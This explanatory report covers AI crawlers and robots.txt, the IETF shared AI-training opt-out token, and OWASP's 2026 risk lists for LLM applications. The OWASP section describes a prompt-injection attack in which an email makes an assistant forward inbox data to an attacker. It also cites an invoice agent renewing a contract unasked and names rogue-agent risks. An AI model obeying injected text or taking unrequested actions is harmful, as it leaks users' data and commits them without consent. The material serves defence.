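A website owner can write a robots.txt rule for a specific crawler only if they know its name. OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, and several AI companies now publish separate names for crawlers that do different jobs. Mehri and colleagues sorted these crawlers by the purpose each company gives.

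| Company | Collecting training data | AI search | Fetching a page for a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Google | Google-Extended (a token, not a crawler) | Googlebot, its general search crawler | None listed |
| Meta | Meta-ExternalAgent | None listed | Meta-ExternalFetcher |
| Perplexity | None listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |

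Because OpenAI's training and search crawlers have separate names, a newspaper can refuse to supply training data and still appear in ChatGPT's search results. Few of the start-ups that Mehri and colleagues studied did this. Of the 569 sites that returned a usable response, 18 blocked a training crawler, 3 blocked an AI search crawler, and 467 named no AI crawler. Start-ups want people to find them, and the researchers run a company that sells measurements of visibility in AI answers, so this sample is weak evidence about publishers. Larger sites have been quicker to write rules. In *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, Calvano (2025) found that almost 21 percent of the 1,000 most popular websites had rules for GPTBot in July 2025.

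Individual artists have had more trouble. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 203 artists for *Somesite I Used To Crawl* and found that 59 percent had never heard of robots.txt. Most artists' websites use hosting services that do not let customers edit the file. Squarespace has a single button to refuse AI crawlers, and 49 of the 293 Squarespace artists in the study had pressed it.

Some large publishers have used robots.txt to bargain with AI companies. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites removed their explicit restrictions on GPTBot. Many belonged to companies that had just signed licensing deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith.

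### Why a rule about fetching cannot govern use

A robots.txt rule can specify a crawler's name and a path, but not a purpose. Developers have worked around this by creating separate names for particular purposes, and each company decides what its names mean. Google, for example, uses Googlebot to fetch pages for its search engine and sends no requests under the name Google-Extended. A site owner who disallows Google-Extended is only asking Google not to use those pages for some of its generative AI. Liu and colleagues point to some evidence that Google-Extended did not at first cover the AI-written answers in Google's search results. Owners can't solve the problem by blocking Googlebot, because their pages would then drop out of ordinary search too.

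OpenAI treats a ban on GPTBot as a statement that the site's content "should not be used in training generative AI foundation models". The site owner still needs separate lines for Anthropic, Meta, and each company that starts crawling later. A policy token, which names a use rather than one company's crawler, would reduce that work. OpenAI plans to support one, according to Search Engine World.

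Developers also get text from sources other than their own crawlers. The non-profit Common Crawl gathers pages with a crawler called CCBot and gives the collection away, and many developers train on it. Cui, Zha and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582,281 robots.txt files for *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* and found 1,583 sites, including the academic publisher Elsevier's, that blocked GPTBot completely but placed no restrictions on CCBot. A rule also covers only one web address. *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, an essay by a musician who opposes opt-out schemes, points out that other people post a composer's music in their videos or a screenshot of a journalist's article, and that no rule on the author's own site covers those copies.

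An AI service can use a page many times after a single permitted fetch. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put unique codes on test pages and then questioned AI services through different customer accounts. The services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answered one customer's question from a copy they had fetched for another. OpenAI's service fetched a fresh copy after about half an hour, while the other two could give outdated answers for a day or more. The site's log recorded one visit but not the later uses.

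### Training and search crawlers

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt by building two small websites and linking to them from other pages. One site's robots.txt file disallowed all crawlers, and the other's disallowed AI crawlers by name. The logs from September 2024 to March 2025 showed nine AI crawlers visiting without being prompted. Seven fetched robots.txt and obeyed it, including OpenAI's GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Meta's Meta-ExternalAgent. ByteDance's Bytespider read the file but fetched the disallowed pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file.

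On this evidence, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reach the "verified" grade for their training crawlers, and OpenAI also reaches it for its search crawler. The verification is narrow because the researchers watched two obscure sites, where a crawler loses nothing of value by obeying, and the test ended in March 2025. They also identified crawlers by their published names and addresses, so they would have missed a company that disguised its crawler. Google can't earn the grade through this kind of test. No crawler uses the name Google-Extended, so server logs can't show whether Google respects it, and outsiders would need to know what went into Gemini's training data.

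Scrapers in general behave worse than these named crawlers. Chen and colleagues summarise earlier measurements showing that scrapers comply less as the rules get stricter, and that AI search crawlers rarely check robots.txt at all. OAI-SearchBot behaves better than that, most likely because "AI search crawler" covers many companies, most of which have less to lose than OpenAI.

Cui and colleagues tried to check whether AI developers obeyed robots.txt by looking for disallowed text in their models' output. They picked news, fashion and other sites that disallowed five AI crawlers, gave each model a sentence from an article, and prompted it to produce the next one. Of 1,796 sentences published before 10 May 2023, Gemini 1.0 Pro closely reproduced 112, Claude 3 Haiku 95 and GPT-4o mini 65. They took this as a sign that the models had memorised content that publishers had refused to supply for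 training.

The test by Cui and colleagues is weak evidence that any crawler broke a rule. OpenAI announced GPTBot three months after the cut-off date for the test sentences, so developers could have collected the articles before the sites had any crawler name to ban. The prompts also supplied words from the missing sentence, which makes a match easier. Cui and colleagues accept that a model could have learned the text from a licensed copy or a data broker. The test is better evidence that models were trained on banned text, which can happen even if the developer's crawler obeyed robots.txt.

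### Fetches at a user's request

When someone asks an AI assistant to read a web page, a program fetches the page at that moment. Developers disagree about whether robots.txt applies to these fetches. Anthropic says its bots respect the file and makes no exception for user requests. Meta and Perplexity say their user-request fetchers ignore it. OpenAI's documentation once listed ChatGPT-User, its fetcher for these requests, among the crawlers that robots.txt controls, but the revised version lists only GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. ICODA, a marketing agency, dates the change to December 2025. OpenAI says that because a user starts each visit, "robots.txt rules may not apply".

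A fair argument for that position is that a browser also fetches pages because a person wants them, and nobody expects a browser to consult robots.txt. RFC 9309 defines crawlers as automated clients and does not mention fetches that a user triggers. But the comparison works best when the user names the page and then reads it. An assistant often chooses the pages itself, and a single question to ChatGPT or Claude can set off 10 to 40 fetches, according to an audit that Chen and colleagues cite. The user then reads a summary, so the publisher gets no reader and shows no advertisement.

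Tests from before OpenAI changed its policy gave conflicting results. Cui and colleagues set up a server whose robots.txt file barred ChatGPT-User from one directory, then asked ChatGPT to summarise a page in that directory. ChatGPT-User read the file and fetched the page anyway. In May 2024 they also asked ChatGPT about current prices and rankings on five commercial sites that banned its fetcher. It got between 36 and 60 percent right, depending on the site, though some of those answers could have come from a search index or another website. When Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on their own sites in November 2024, ChatGPT-User and Meta's assistant both read the file and obeyed it. OpenAI may have fixed the behaviour between the tests, or the fetcher may have been inconsistent.

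Chen and colleagues tested the newer policy between September and November 2026. They asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI about pages on their own two sites, tagging each address so they could trace every visit to the service that caused it. Claude-User requested robots.txt before fetching pages and again after about an hour, well within the standard's recommended 24-hour limit. ChatGPT-User never requested it. Because their files allowed every crawler to visit every page, the test could show which services check robots.txt but not whether any would violate a ban. Still, a service that never requests the file is unlikely to obey it, and OpenAI no longer promises that ChatGPT-User will.

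OpenAI made a promise, kept it in at least one test, and withdrew it a year later without a penalty. The advertisers' alliance had done much the same with Do Not Track. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, counted a more than fifteenfold increase in fetches of this kind on its network over the year before the withdrawal. Growth on that scale would have made the promise harder to keep, though OpenAI gave a different reason for withdrawing it.

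xAI's conduct is harder to judge because its fetcher does not identify itself. Its requests carried the labels of ordinary Mac browsers, and 8,286 of them came from 7,774 different addresses. Each question set off a median of six requests, against one for OpenAI and Anthropic. Chen and colleagues saw no request for robots.txt that they could attribute to xAI, but a request under a browser's name would have been impossible to trace. xAI's documentation does not mention whether it follows the file. An owner who wants to refuse xAI has no name to write on the user-agent line.

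Companies outside the frontier group have a poor record of following robots.txt. Liu and colleagues tested 23 fetchers that third parties ran for apps inside ChatGPT. Only one read and obeyed robots.txt, and 20 never requested it. People could therefore often use an app to get a page that ChatGPT's own fetcher would have refused to fetch at the time. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2024), the AI search company Perplexity ignored robots.txt in 2024 and then offered publishers a share of its revenue. Cui and colleagues also reported that PerplexityBot reached current content on sites that disallowed it, although Perplexity had said the crawler followed robots.txt.

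Site owners can enforce their wishes by setting their servers to refuse requests from crawlers. Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites in October 2024, first identifying themselves as an ordinary browser and then using two of Anthropic's crawler names. At least 1,433 sites refused the Anthropic names, and only 35 of those also listed them in robots.txt. Blocking is stronger than a robots.txt request, but it also relies on crawlers giving their real names. It misses a crawler that poses as a browser, so developers who follow the convention are the easiest to block.

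### llms.txt

Site owners can adopt a format without developers taking any notice, as happened with llms.txt, a newer file than robots.txt. Jeremy Howard proposed it in 2024 as a guide for language models, with plain versions of a site's pages in Markdown, a simple text format. It mainly helps models read a site and places no limits on crawlers, though trade articles often describe it as a set of rules for them. A developer would therefore give up nothing by supporting it.

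Google has said that it does not support llms.txt, and no AI company has confirmed that its crawlers follow it, according to Search Engine Land's *New web standards could redefine how AI models use your content*. Chen and colleagues requested the file from 776 popular sites, and 213 returned something. None of those 213 sites served its homepage in Markdown at the addresses specified in Howard's proposal. None of the AI fetchers that the researchers could identify requested Markdown, and OpenAI's fetcher rejected a Markdown test page as an unsupported type.

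## The shared signal for refusing AI training

Since January 2025 an open group at the IETF has been working on a signal that would cover how a page is used. Website owners could then write one statement for every AI developer instead of a separate rule for each company. On 30 October 2026 four frontier developers backed a signal of this kind, which an Anthropic employee had submitted that day as an individual draft, not one of the group's own.

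### A charter without enforcement

According to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026), the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI partly prompted the IETF's effort. Companies that sign the code promise to respect preferences that websites express in machine-readable form. Alissa Cooper is a former chair of the IETF who now runs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a policy research centre.

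The IETF approved the charter of the AI Preferences Working Group (AIPREF) on 7 January 2025, according to the history in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. The charter asks for a vocabulary of uses, at least one way to attach preferences to content, and a method for reconciling conflicting preferences. Because the vocabulary is separate from the means of attachment, the same terms can appear in robots.txt, in the headers a server sends with each page, or inside a file. Data embedded in a photograph can remain in it when somebody copies it to another site, but the original site's robots.txt is not copied with it.

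The IETF's charter also excludes several topics, including technical enforcement of preferences, crawler authentication, and auditing of AI training. The group can therefore deliver only a format for stating preferences, and any restraint has to come from elsewhere. W3C's Do Not Track group had tried to define what recipients of its signal must do, but could not agree. AIPREF avoided that dispute from the start. The vocabulary's editors are Paul Keller of Open Future, a digital policy organisation, and Martin Thomson of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Keller and Thomson (2026) write in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* that a recipient "has a choice whether to follow those preferences", and they take no position on when it should.

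That left the group to define the uses, which proved hard because a site can refuse only the uses defined in the vocabulary.

### Training, search and everything else

The list of uses has shrunk with successive drafts, as the versions in the IETF archive show.

| Version of the vocabulary | Uses a site could allow or disallow |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Automated processing, AI training, generative AI training, AI use, search |
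| September 2025 | Automated processing, AI training, generative AI training, search |
| August 2026 | AI model training, search |

In the August 2026 text, AI model training means using a page or file to "modify the learned parameters" of a model that generates text, images or other synthetic content. (Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.) Training a chatbot on a newspaper's archive counts, and so does fine-tuning it on a few articles. Training a spam filter does not count, because it generates no content, and neither does pasting an article into a chatbot's prompt, which leaves the parameters unchanged. If a developer has one model paraphrase an article and then trains a second model on the paraphrase, it is arguable whether the developer has used the article to modify the second model.

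Cooper says search took longer and caused more heated discussion. Keller and Thomson's draft limits search to applications whose main purpose is to select pages and send people to them. Each result must link to the page's original location, excerpts must help people judge whether a result is relevant, and summaries do not qualify. A site that allows search also allows the training of models used only for search, such as one that ranks results.

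If a newspaper allows search and disallows training, the first preference covers Google's ordinary list of links and the second covers the training of Gemini. Neither covers the AI-written summary above the links, because producing it changes no model parameters and the definition of search excludes it. The newspaper's preference about summaries is therefore "unknown", and the draft does not recommend a default for unknown preferences. Judging by the Pew figures on clicks, publishers probably worry most about this use.

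The group has tried to cover this gap under several names, including "AI use", "inference" and "grounding", which means giving a model retrieved pages to base its answer on. Cooper describes these discussions as contentious and unfinished. A broad category such as "automated processing" creates another problem because, read literally, it includes spam filters, translation tools and screen readers for blind people. On 3 November 2026, a participant opened a discussion of accessibility on the IETF group's mailing list.

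A narrow category raises the question of who is using the page. In late August Nate Hake asked the list what counts as "directly provided by the user", and in October he asked why the group was protecting "non-consensual" AI use on users' behalf. Few people would expect a publisher's preference to stop a reader from pasting an article into a chatbot. But OpenAI already treats ChatGPT-User's fetches as started by users, so a broadly worded exemption for users could remove most of what an inference category covers.

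### Two missed deadlines

The charter gave the working group until the end of August 2025 to send both the vocabulary and the attachment method to the IETF's steering group. At that point the vocabulary was only at the working group's own last call, which ran until 18 September, according to the *WG Last Call* thread, which includes a message from the chair, Mark Nottingham. The call ended without consensus, and five days later the area director, Mike Bishop, moved both deadlines to August 2026.

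The group missed those as well. The August 2026 vocabulary carries a warning that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS" in whole or in part. *AIPREF Content-Usage*, a guide from the software vendor Lumar, reports that the attachment draft had lapsed by 22 August and that the only use it found was in the draft authors' own demonstrations. The group met in person at the end of August, and Thomson posted the resulting changes to the list. A new version of the vocabulary followed on 14 September. According to Cooper, by early November only some wording in the definition of training remained open, and the group had provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search.

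While the AIPREF working group debated, AI developers could keep following their own rules, as advertisers had during the Do Not Track talks. Unlike the advertisers, the developers responded with their own proposal.

### 30 October 2026

At 15:39 UTC on 30 October, Kevin Kelley, Anthropic's technical lead for standards, told the AIPREF mailing list that he had submitted a new draft. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would support it, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. The draft is ten pages long, and its main example is three lines of robots.txt:

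```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The first line holds a policy token, which looks like a crawler's name although no crawler uses it. A company that supports the token fetches the site's robots.txt, looks for a group under this name, and compares each page's path with the group's rules. The page /news/floods.html matches only the disallow rule, "/", so the site owner's stated preference is against training on it. The page /press-kit/logo.html matches both rules, and the longest match wins, as it does for ordinary crawlers. The allow rule matches eleven characters and the disallow rule matches one, so the stated preference is in favour of training on that page.

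Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* how the token differs from ordinary crawler rules. A group marked with a star never applies to it, so a site that tells every crawler to stay away has still expressed no preference about training. The token also governs only what a company does with a page after its crawler fetches it, so a site that wants to prevent the visit still needs a rule for each crawler or a block on its server.

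Because the token governs how pages are used, it can cover pages collected for other purposes, such as search. The invented newspaper in the previous section let OpenAI's search crawler fetch everything. If the newspaper added Kelley's three lines and OpenAI applied the token to all of its crawlers, OpenAI would know that the newspaper did not want pages collected for search to be used for training.

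AIPREF's own attachment draft already had a way to express the same preference. *AI Preference Attachment* (2025) adds a new kind of rule to robots.txt. With the labels from the August vocabulary, Kelley's example would look roughly like this:

```
User-Agent: *
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /press-kit/ train-ai=y
```

This version can handle more uses, since a site could add "search=y" to the same line. But existing software does not support Content-Usage lines, and Google's parser discards lines it does not recognise. Kelley's token needs no new kind of line, and most programs that read robots.txt can already find a group by name and apply its rules, so companies can support it quickly. Cooper calls this the proposal's main advantage. Gary Illyes, an editor of the attachment draft, works for Google, which then announced support for Kelley's version instead.

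Parts of the draft were still unclear a week later. On 5 November, JF Farny wrote to the list to distinguish "no preference" from a default of "allowed" and from a preference in favour. The distinction matters to a publisher that disallows training on its archive and says nothing about the rest of its site, because a company might take that silence for consent. The next day Farny asked which party a reading of robots.txt binds, and for how long. Developers keep training data for years, so a preference that applies only at the time of download would protect much less than one that continues to apply to the copy.

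### One line, different effects

The four companies promised to read the same token, but not on the same date or with the same consequences.

| Company | Start | What else changes for a site |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No date given; work had begun by 30 October 2026 | Nothing announced |
| Google | Early 2027 | Refusing training also removes the site from Gemini's grounding, unless it has a separate Google-Extended rule |
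| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Older tags stop working as AI controls; grounding gets its own setting |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Nothing announced; rules for GPTBot and other crawlers still apply |

Google will treat a site that refuses training through the shared token as if it had also disallowed Google-Extended, Google's own token. Google-Extended covers both the training of future Gemini models and the grounding of answers in the Gemini app and on Vertex AI, Google's platform for business customers. Google will therefore apply the refusal to grounding as well, although the line means only "no training" in Kelley's draft. A publisher can write an explicit rule allowing Google-Extended to keep its pages in Gemini's answers. But according to Sasson, Google's documentation offers no way to accept grounding and refuse training, so that publisher would probably be agreeing to both.

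The token doesn't affect the AI summaries in Google's search results. Those have a separate control in Search Console, Google's tool for website owners, and Google developed it under pressure from a regulator. Google told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority in March 2026 that it was working on an opt-out. By June the authority had made one compulsory and Google had begun testing it, PPC Land reported.

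Microsoft separates the two uses. Its grounding preference defaults to "allow", and site owners can set it for each page. A middle setting lets Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, draw on a page but excludes the grounding service that Microsoft sells to other businesses. Refusing grounding may make a page appear less often in AI answers but does not change its ordinary Bing ranking.

Sites that already opted out of Microsoft's AI uses have the most work to do, because the two older tags they used, NoArchive and NoCache, will stop working as opt-outs on 1 March 2027. Once Microsoft detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it will ignore the old tags on the rest of the site. An owner who converts 50 of 10,000 tagged pages as a trial could open the other 9,950 to AI use. From 15 December 2026, owners of sites with the old tags can set a temporary preference that will expire on 30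 September 2027, according to *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026).

OpenAI's promise may be narrower than the definition it builds on. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* refers to "foundational generative AI training", whereas the vocabulary covers any change to a generative model's parameters. Fine-tuning a finished model on a publisher's articles clearly meets the vocabulary's definition but might not fall under OpenAI's phrase. OpenAI has also not explained which preference applies if a site allows GPTBot but refuses training through the token. Under Keller and Thomson's draft, the more restrictive preference applies, but nothing obliges OpenAI to follow that rule.

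Meta has not committed to the token, though its spokesman Andy Stone said the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). According to the trade site that published Sasson's article, Meta's new commercial terms, which took effect on 30 October, the day of the other companies' announcements, let it crawl and train on the websites of businesses that use its products. xAI was not among the companies behind the announcement either.

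### Signals that started with publishers

Other signals had at least as much formal standing as Kelley's but drew no comparable promise from developers. By Cooper's count, the IETF receives more than 1,000 individual drafts each year. One of them, *AIPREF Content Signals* (2025), proposed preferences about AI training and search and was due to expire in April 2026. Cloudflare (2025) had launched a policy of the same name on 24 September 2025, the day after AIPREF's deadlines slipped. It lets any website owner add usage preferences to robots.txt for free, including a refusal of AI overviews and inference, an issue AIPREF has not been able to settle.

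Cloudflare can offer such a signal to many website owners because it carries their traffic. But it cannot see what a developer does with a page after fetching it, so compliance with the owner's preference about use depends on the developer's goodwill.

Really Simple Licensing, or RSL, is a standard that lets publishers state the terms, including payment, on which AI companies may use their content. Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard* reports early support for RSL but describes it as unclear whether AI companies would comply. The group behind RSL believes that its terms are legally enforceable. Leeds, one of its leaders, cited the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case as a sign of what is at stake. That case concerned pirated books, so it reveals little about what would happen to a company that downloads a public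 web page and ignores the attached licence.

At least one collective scheme has since gained a paying licensee. In November 2026, Yahoo became the first licensee of the Internet Licensing Collective, which offers publishers payment for content that appears in AI search (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). Yahoo is itself a large publisher and does not train frontier models, so its participation is weak evidence about the companies that do.

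Publishers can evidently spread a signal among themselves without any developer agreeing to read it, as happened with llms.txt. Kelley's token had developers' support first. Four of them promised to read a line that, as Kelley noted, no published robots.txt file yet contained. Cooper thinks this support could make the token the de facto standard whatever the IETF decides, if enough site owners edit their files. The developers' backing counted for more here than formal status did, since Kelley's draft had less standing than the attachment draft that AIPREF had adopted.

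The variety of signals also causes a problem for publishers. Keller and Thomson point out that a company can act only on the kinds of signal its software reads. A site owner who refused training through Cloudflare's policy in 2025 may think that is enough, but has not stated any preference through the shared token.

### What the group contributed

AIPREF deserves credit for the signal's wording. Kelley's draft uses the group's definition of AI training, and OpenAI acknowledges that the signal draws on the group's vocabulary. People from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had taken an active part in the discussions, though OpenAI had contributed very little, according to Cooper. Competitors need to agree on what a use is before they can share a name for it. On this view, the companies acted before the standard was finished, much as crawlers followed robots.txt long before it became an RFC.

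Cooper's article gives reasons for a less generous view. AIPREF had already adopted two other drafts, and it had not even considered Kelley's when the companies announced their support. Alex Springer, technical lead at SPUR, a coalition of publishers that works on standards, called this "the antithesis" of the standards process. The group may still adopt the draft, rewrite it or merge it into its own drafts. But companies that have already built support for one version will be reluctant to change it, and the improved edition of Certificate Transparency failed for much the same reason.

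The companies' choice of which uses to cover matters more than their breach of etiquette. They can't be faulted for leaving out inference, which has no agreed definition. Leaving out search is harder to justify, because the group had provisionally agreed on most of its definition. Cooper observes that two of the four companies represent almost the entire web search market, and that they could have made it simple for sites to declare "search: yes; AI training: no".

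Google and Microsoft could reply that a site can already allow search by admitting their search crawlers. That argument is weaker for Google because the pages Googlebot collects also feed its AI summaries, which AIPREF's definition of search excludes. A search token with that definition would have separated links from summaries across the whole web, and Google had introduced its own control over summaries only under pressure from a regulator. Microsoft has a better case because it voluntarily offered a separate control for grounding, although it wrote the terms itself and set the default to "allow".

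The companies' incentives explain the pattern fairly well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already let sites refuse training by using company-specific names, and reading one more name takes little work. The main drawback for the companies is that a single line makes refusing easier, so more sites may do it. A right to refuse inference would hurt them more, because assistants need current pages to answer questions about current events. It seems that the open group defined "AI training" and the companies determined which of the group's definitions would have any effect.

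Publishers also object to the default. Springer reads the draft as permitting training unless a site opts out. Kelley's draft describes a missing group as expressing no preference, which is slightly different, but a developer that trains on everything without an objection will behave the same way under either description. OpenAI posted an article titled *Fair use benefits everyone* on the day it announced its support. AI companies rely on fair use, an exception in US copyright law, when they train on work without permission, and a voluntary signal does not affect that legal argument.

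### A pledge that server logs cannot test

All four companies have reached the "pledged" grade, though for a norm about data use rather than severe harm. Anthropic may have gone further, but the accounts conflict. Kelley wrote on 30 October that Anthropic had started implementing the draft, without saying when it would take effect. Owen (2026), in *What the new AI scraping opt-out means for your content*, citing The Verge, listed Anthropic as the only company that already honoured the token. Abu-Fadel wrote on 10 November that Anthropic was rolling out support. "Implemented" would be premature, because Kelley's account is first-hand and reports only that work had started.

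Reaching "verified" will be harder for the shared token than it was for GPTBot or ClaudeBot, whose forbidden visits would show up in a server's logs. The shared token permits the visit, so, as with Google-Extended, only the training data could show whether a company complied. In *One Signal, Three Decisions*, Phillips (2026) also complains that publishers have no way to confirm that anyone has complied.

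A site owner could plant an invented sentence on a page that disallows training, then prompt later models to complete it. If a model reproduced the sentence, that would be good evidence that it was trained on the sentence, but the company might have taken it from another site that copied the page. If the model failed to reproduce it, that would prove almost nothing, since models memorise only a small part of their training data. Cui and colleagues ran into the same limits when they prompted models for news articles. Better evidence would require an auditor with access to the training data, and AIPREF's charter rules out work on auditing.

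Companies can also honour the token and still train on a publisher's work. Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer at Raptive, which works with publishers, called the token "window dressing" because the four companies have not promised to stop buying material from third-party scrapers or using collections such as Common Crawl. He still thinks it is worth having as one control among many.

The low share of crawler requests that go to robots.txt cannot show that AI companies ignore the file. Abu-Fadel reports that ScalePost, a firm that measures visibility in AI services, counted about 1 billion requests from the four companies' crawlers over 30 days across more than 50 publisher properties, and only 0.15 percent were for robots.txt. That share amounts to 1.5 million requests, or up to about 1,000 a day for each property. A crawler that reads the file once a day and then fetches thousands of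 pages is following the standard.

The IETF met in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November 2026, with AIPREF sessions on the schedule. On 28 November Phillips still described the token as an individual draft without formal status and gave the same start dates for Google and Microsoft. Kelley's draft will expire on 3 May 2027 unless he updates it. Nottingham had meanwhile polled the group about holding another meeting in February, when Microsoft plans to begin honouring the token.

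## OWASP's lists of security risks for AI applications

Following OWASP's lists of AI security risks requires companies to change how they design their products, whereas a developer can honour a training opt-out by reading one more line in a file. The lists are mainly for companies that don't train models. The best-known list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, covers software that runs on a large language model (LLM), such as a customer-service chatbot or an assistant that sorts email. Each entry describes one way such software can go wrong, with example attacks and recommended defences. OWASP (2026) presents the latest edition as a guide for developers, software architects, security teams and chief information security officers. Most entries concern ordinary security problems, such as stolen data, rather than the catastrophic risks in California's law.

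### The making of the 2026 ranking

Steve Wilson, a software executive, started OWASP's list of risks for LLM applications in 2023. In a chapter of his O'Reilly book, *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, he recalls showing his draft to the author of OWASP's original web list without mentioning that a machine had produced most of it. Practitioners have voted on the order since then. The OWASP GenAI Security Project reports hundreds of contributors to the 2026 edition, released on 3 August.

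That edition is the first to use records of actual incidents. According to ReversingLabs, a security firm that interviewed Wilson, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail for text-sorting programs to assign a type of risk. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project's leaders gave the incident data enough weight to move an entry when it differed sharply from the vote, but they did not want one unusual year of data to overrule the practitioners who defend these systems.

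| Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text the model reads changes its behaviour in ways the builder did not intend | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals private or confidential data | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | The model can take damaging actions that its task does not require | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | A model, dataset or component from elsewhere is compromised | 3 | 4 |
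| Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with what the model learns from | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | Requests run up huge costs or exhaust the service | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | People or programs act on a false answer | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Outsiders extract instructions meant to stay hidden | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Attackers exploit the document store the model searches | 8 | 9 |
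| Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it | 5 | 10 |

Practitioners ranked prompt injection first in the vote, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes this to security teams working so hard to stop these attacks that few successful ones reach a public database.

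The three-to-one weighting does not by itself explain why prompt injection stayed first. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh or lower on incidents. If the project had taken a weighted average of each entry's places in the two rankings, prompt injection would have averaged at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's guide to the new edition, describes sensitive information disclosure as the one entry where the vote and the incidents fully agree. If that entry came second on both, its average would be 2, which would put it ahead of prompt injection. Either the project combined scores instead of places, and prompt injection won the vote by a wide margin, or the leaders settled the order by judgement.

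OWASP's explanation is plausible, but it could be used to defend any entry that voters favour. Few recorded incidents could mean strong defences or a small risk. The records may also list a leak that began with an injected instruction simply as a leak. Telling these possibilities apart requires a count of attempted attacks as well as successful ones, which some developers publish. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that, in figures from one of Anthropic's system cards, persistent attackers got past the defences more than half the time, which supports the voters' judgement.

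Misinformation was near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, the widest gap on the list, and it rose only two places. The project also kept an entry in first place when the incidents suggested a lower rank. Both results follow from the weights, so the 2026 ranking still mainly reflects a survey of expert opinion.

Excessive agency caused no such difficulty, because the two measures agreed. When the list began, many of the applications companies built only answered questions. By 2026, companies were commonly giving models tools, files and permission to act, so a model's mistake could do damage directly.

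### A mailbox assistant

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the text from the previous edition, attributes the risk to models having tools they don't need, tools having wider permissions than the task requires, or models taking serious actions without anyone's approval. The entry applies whether the model went wrong because of an attack, an ordinary error or something else.

OWASP's example is an assistant that summarises a person's incoming email. The assistant only needs to read messages, but its developer has installed an extension that can also send them. An attacker emails the user a message containing instructions for the model. The model follows them, searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker.

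The attack fails if the developer removes any one of the conditions it depends on. An extension that can only read mail gives the model no way to send anything. If the assistant logs in with read-only permission, the mail service will reject any attempt by the extension to send. If the user has to review each message and press "send", they have a chance to notice an email they never asked for. A limit on sending wouldn't stop the theft but would reduce the loss. At five messages an hour, an attack that starts at midnight could forward at most 40 by eight in the morning.

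None of these defences requires the model to recognise the trick. The 2026 edition recommends the same approach for all ten risks, and Invicti quotes its advice to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled". Wilson told ReversingLabs that prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection when the list began. SQL injection is an attack on databases that careful programming can largely prevent, and the comparison turned out to be wrong. A program can send a database its commands and data separately, but an LLM reads both in one stream of text, as Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo pointed out. Defences can therefore make a successful attack less likely but can't rule it out.

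The remedies differ in how easily an outsider could check them. An auditor can check whether the assistant's login is read-only. The general rule behind that remedy, to grant only the minimum necessary, can't be checked this way, because somebody must first decide what the task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example in which that decision is hard. An agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, so a check of its permissions alone could pass this agent, even though nobody asked it to commit the company to a contract.

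Some practitioners think the entry gives the wrong advice. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, argued to ReversingLabs that an AI system with little freedom to act can't find and repair its own security gaps, so limiting it could leave a company less secure. He would focus on detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, defended the OWASP approach, arguing that permissions can be completely predictable even when a model isn't. The two proposals are compatible for most tasks. Maccherone's matters most for agents that maintain software, and it offers little to the owner of the mailbox, since learning from a theft doesn't recover the stolen email.

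### The list for agents

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, dated 2026, on 9 December 2025. It ranks risks that arise when a model plans and acts with some independence, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*. These risks include an attacker replacing an agent's goal, the misuse of its tools or privileges, and the poisoning of its memory, which can affect work long after the attack. The last risk on the list is rogue agents.

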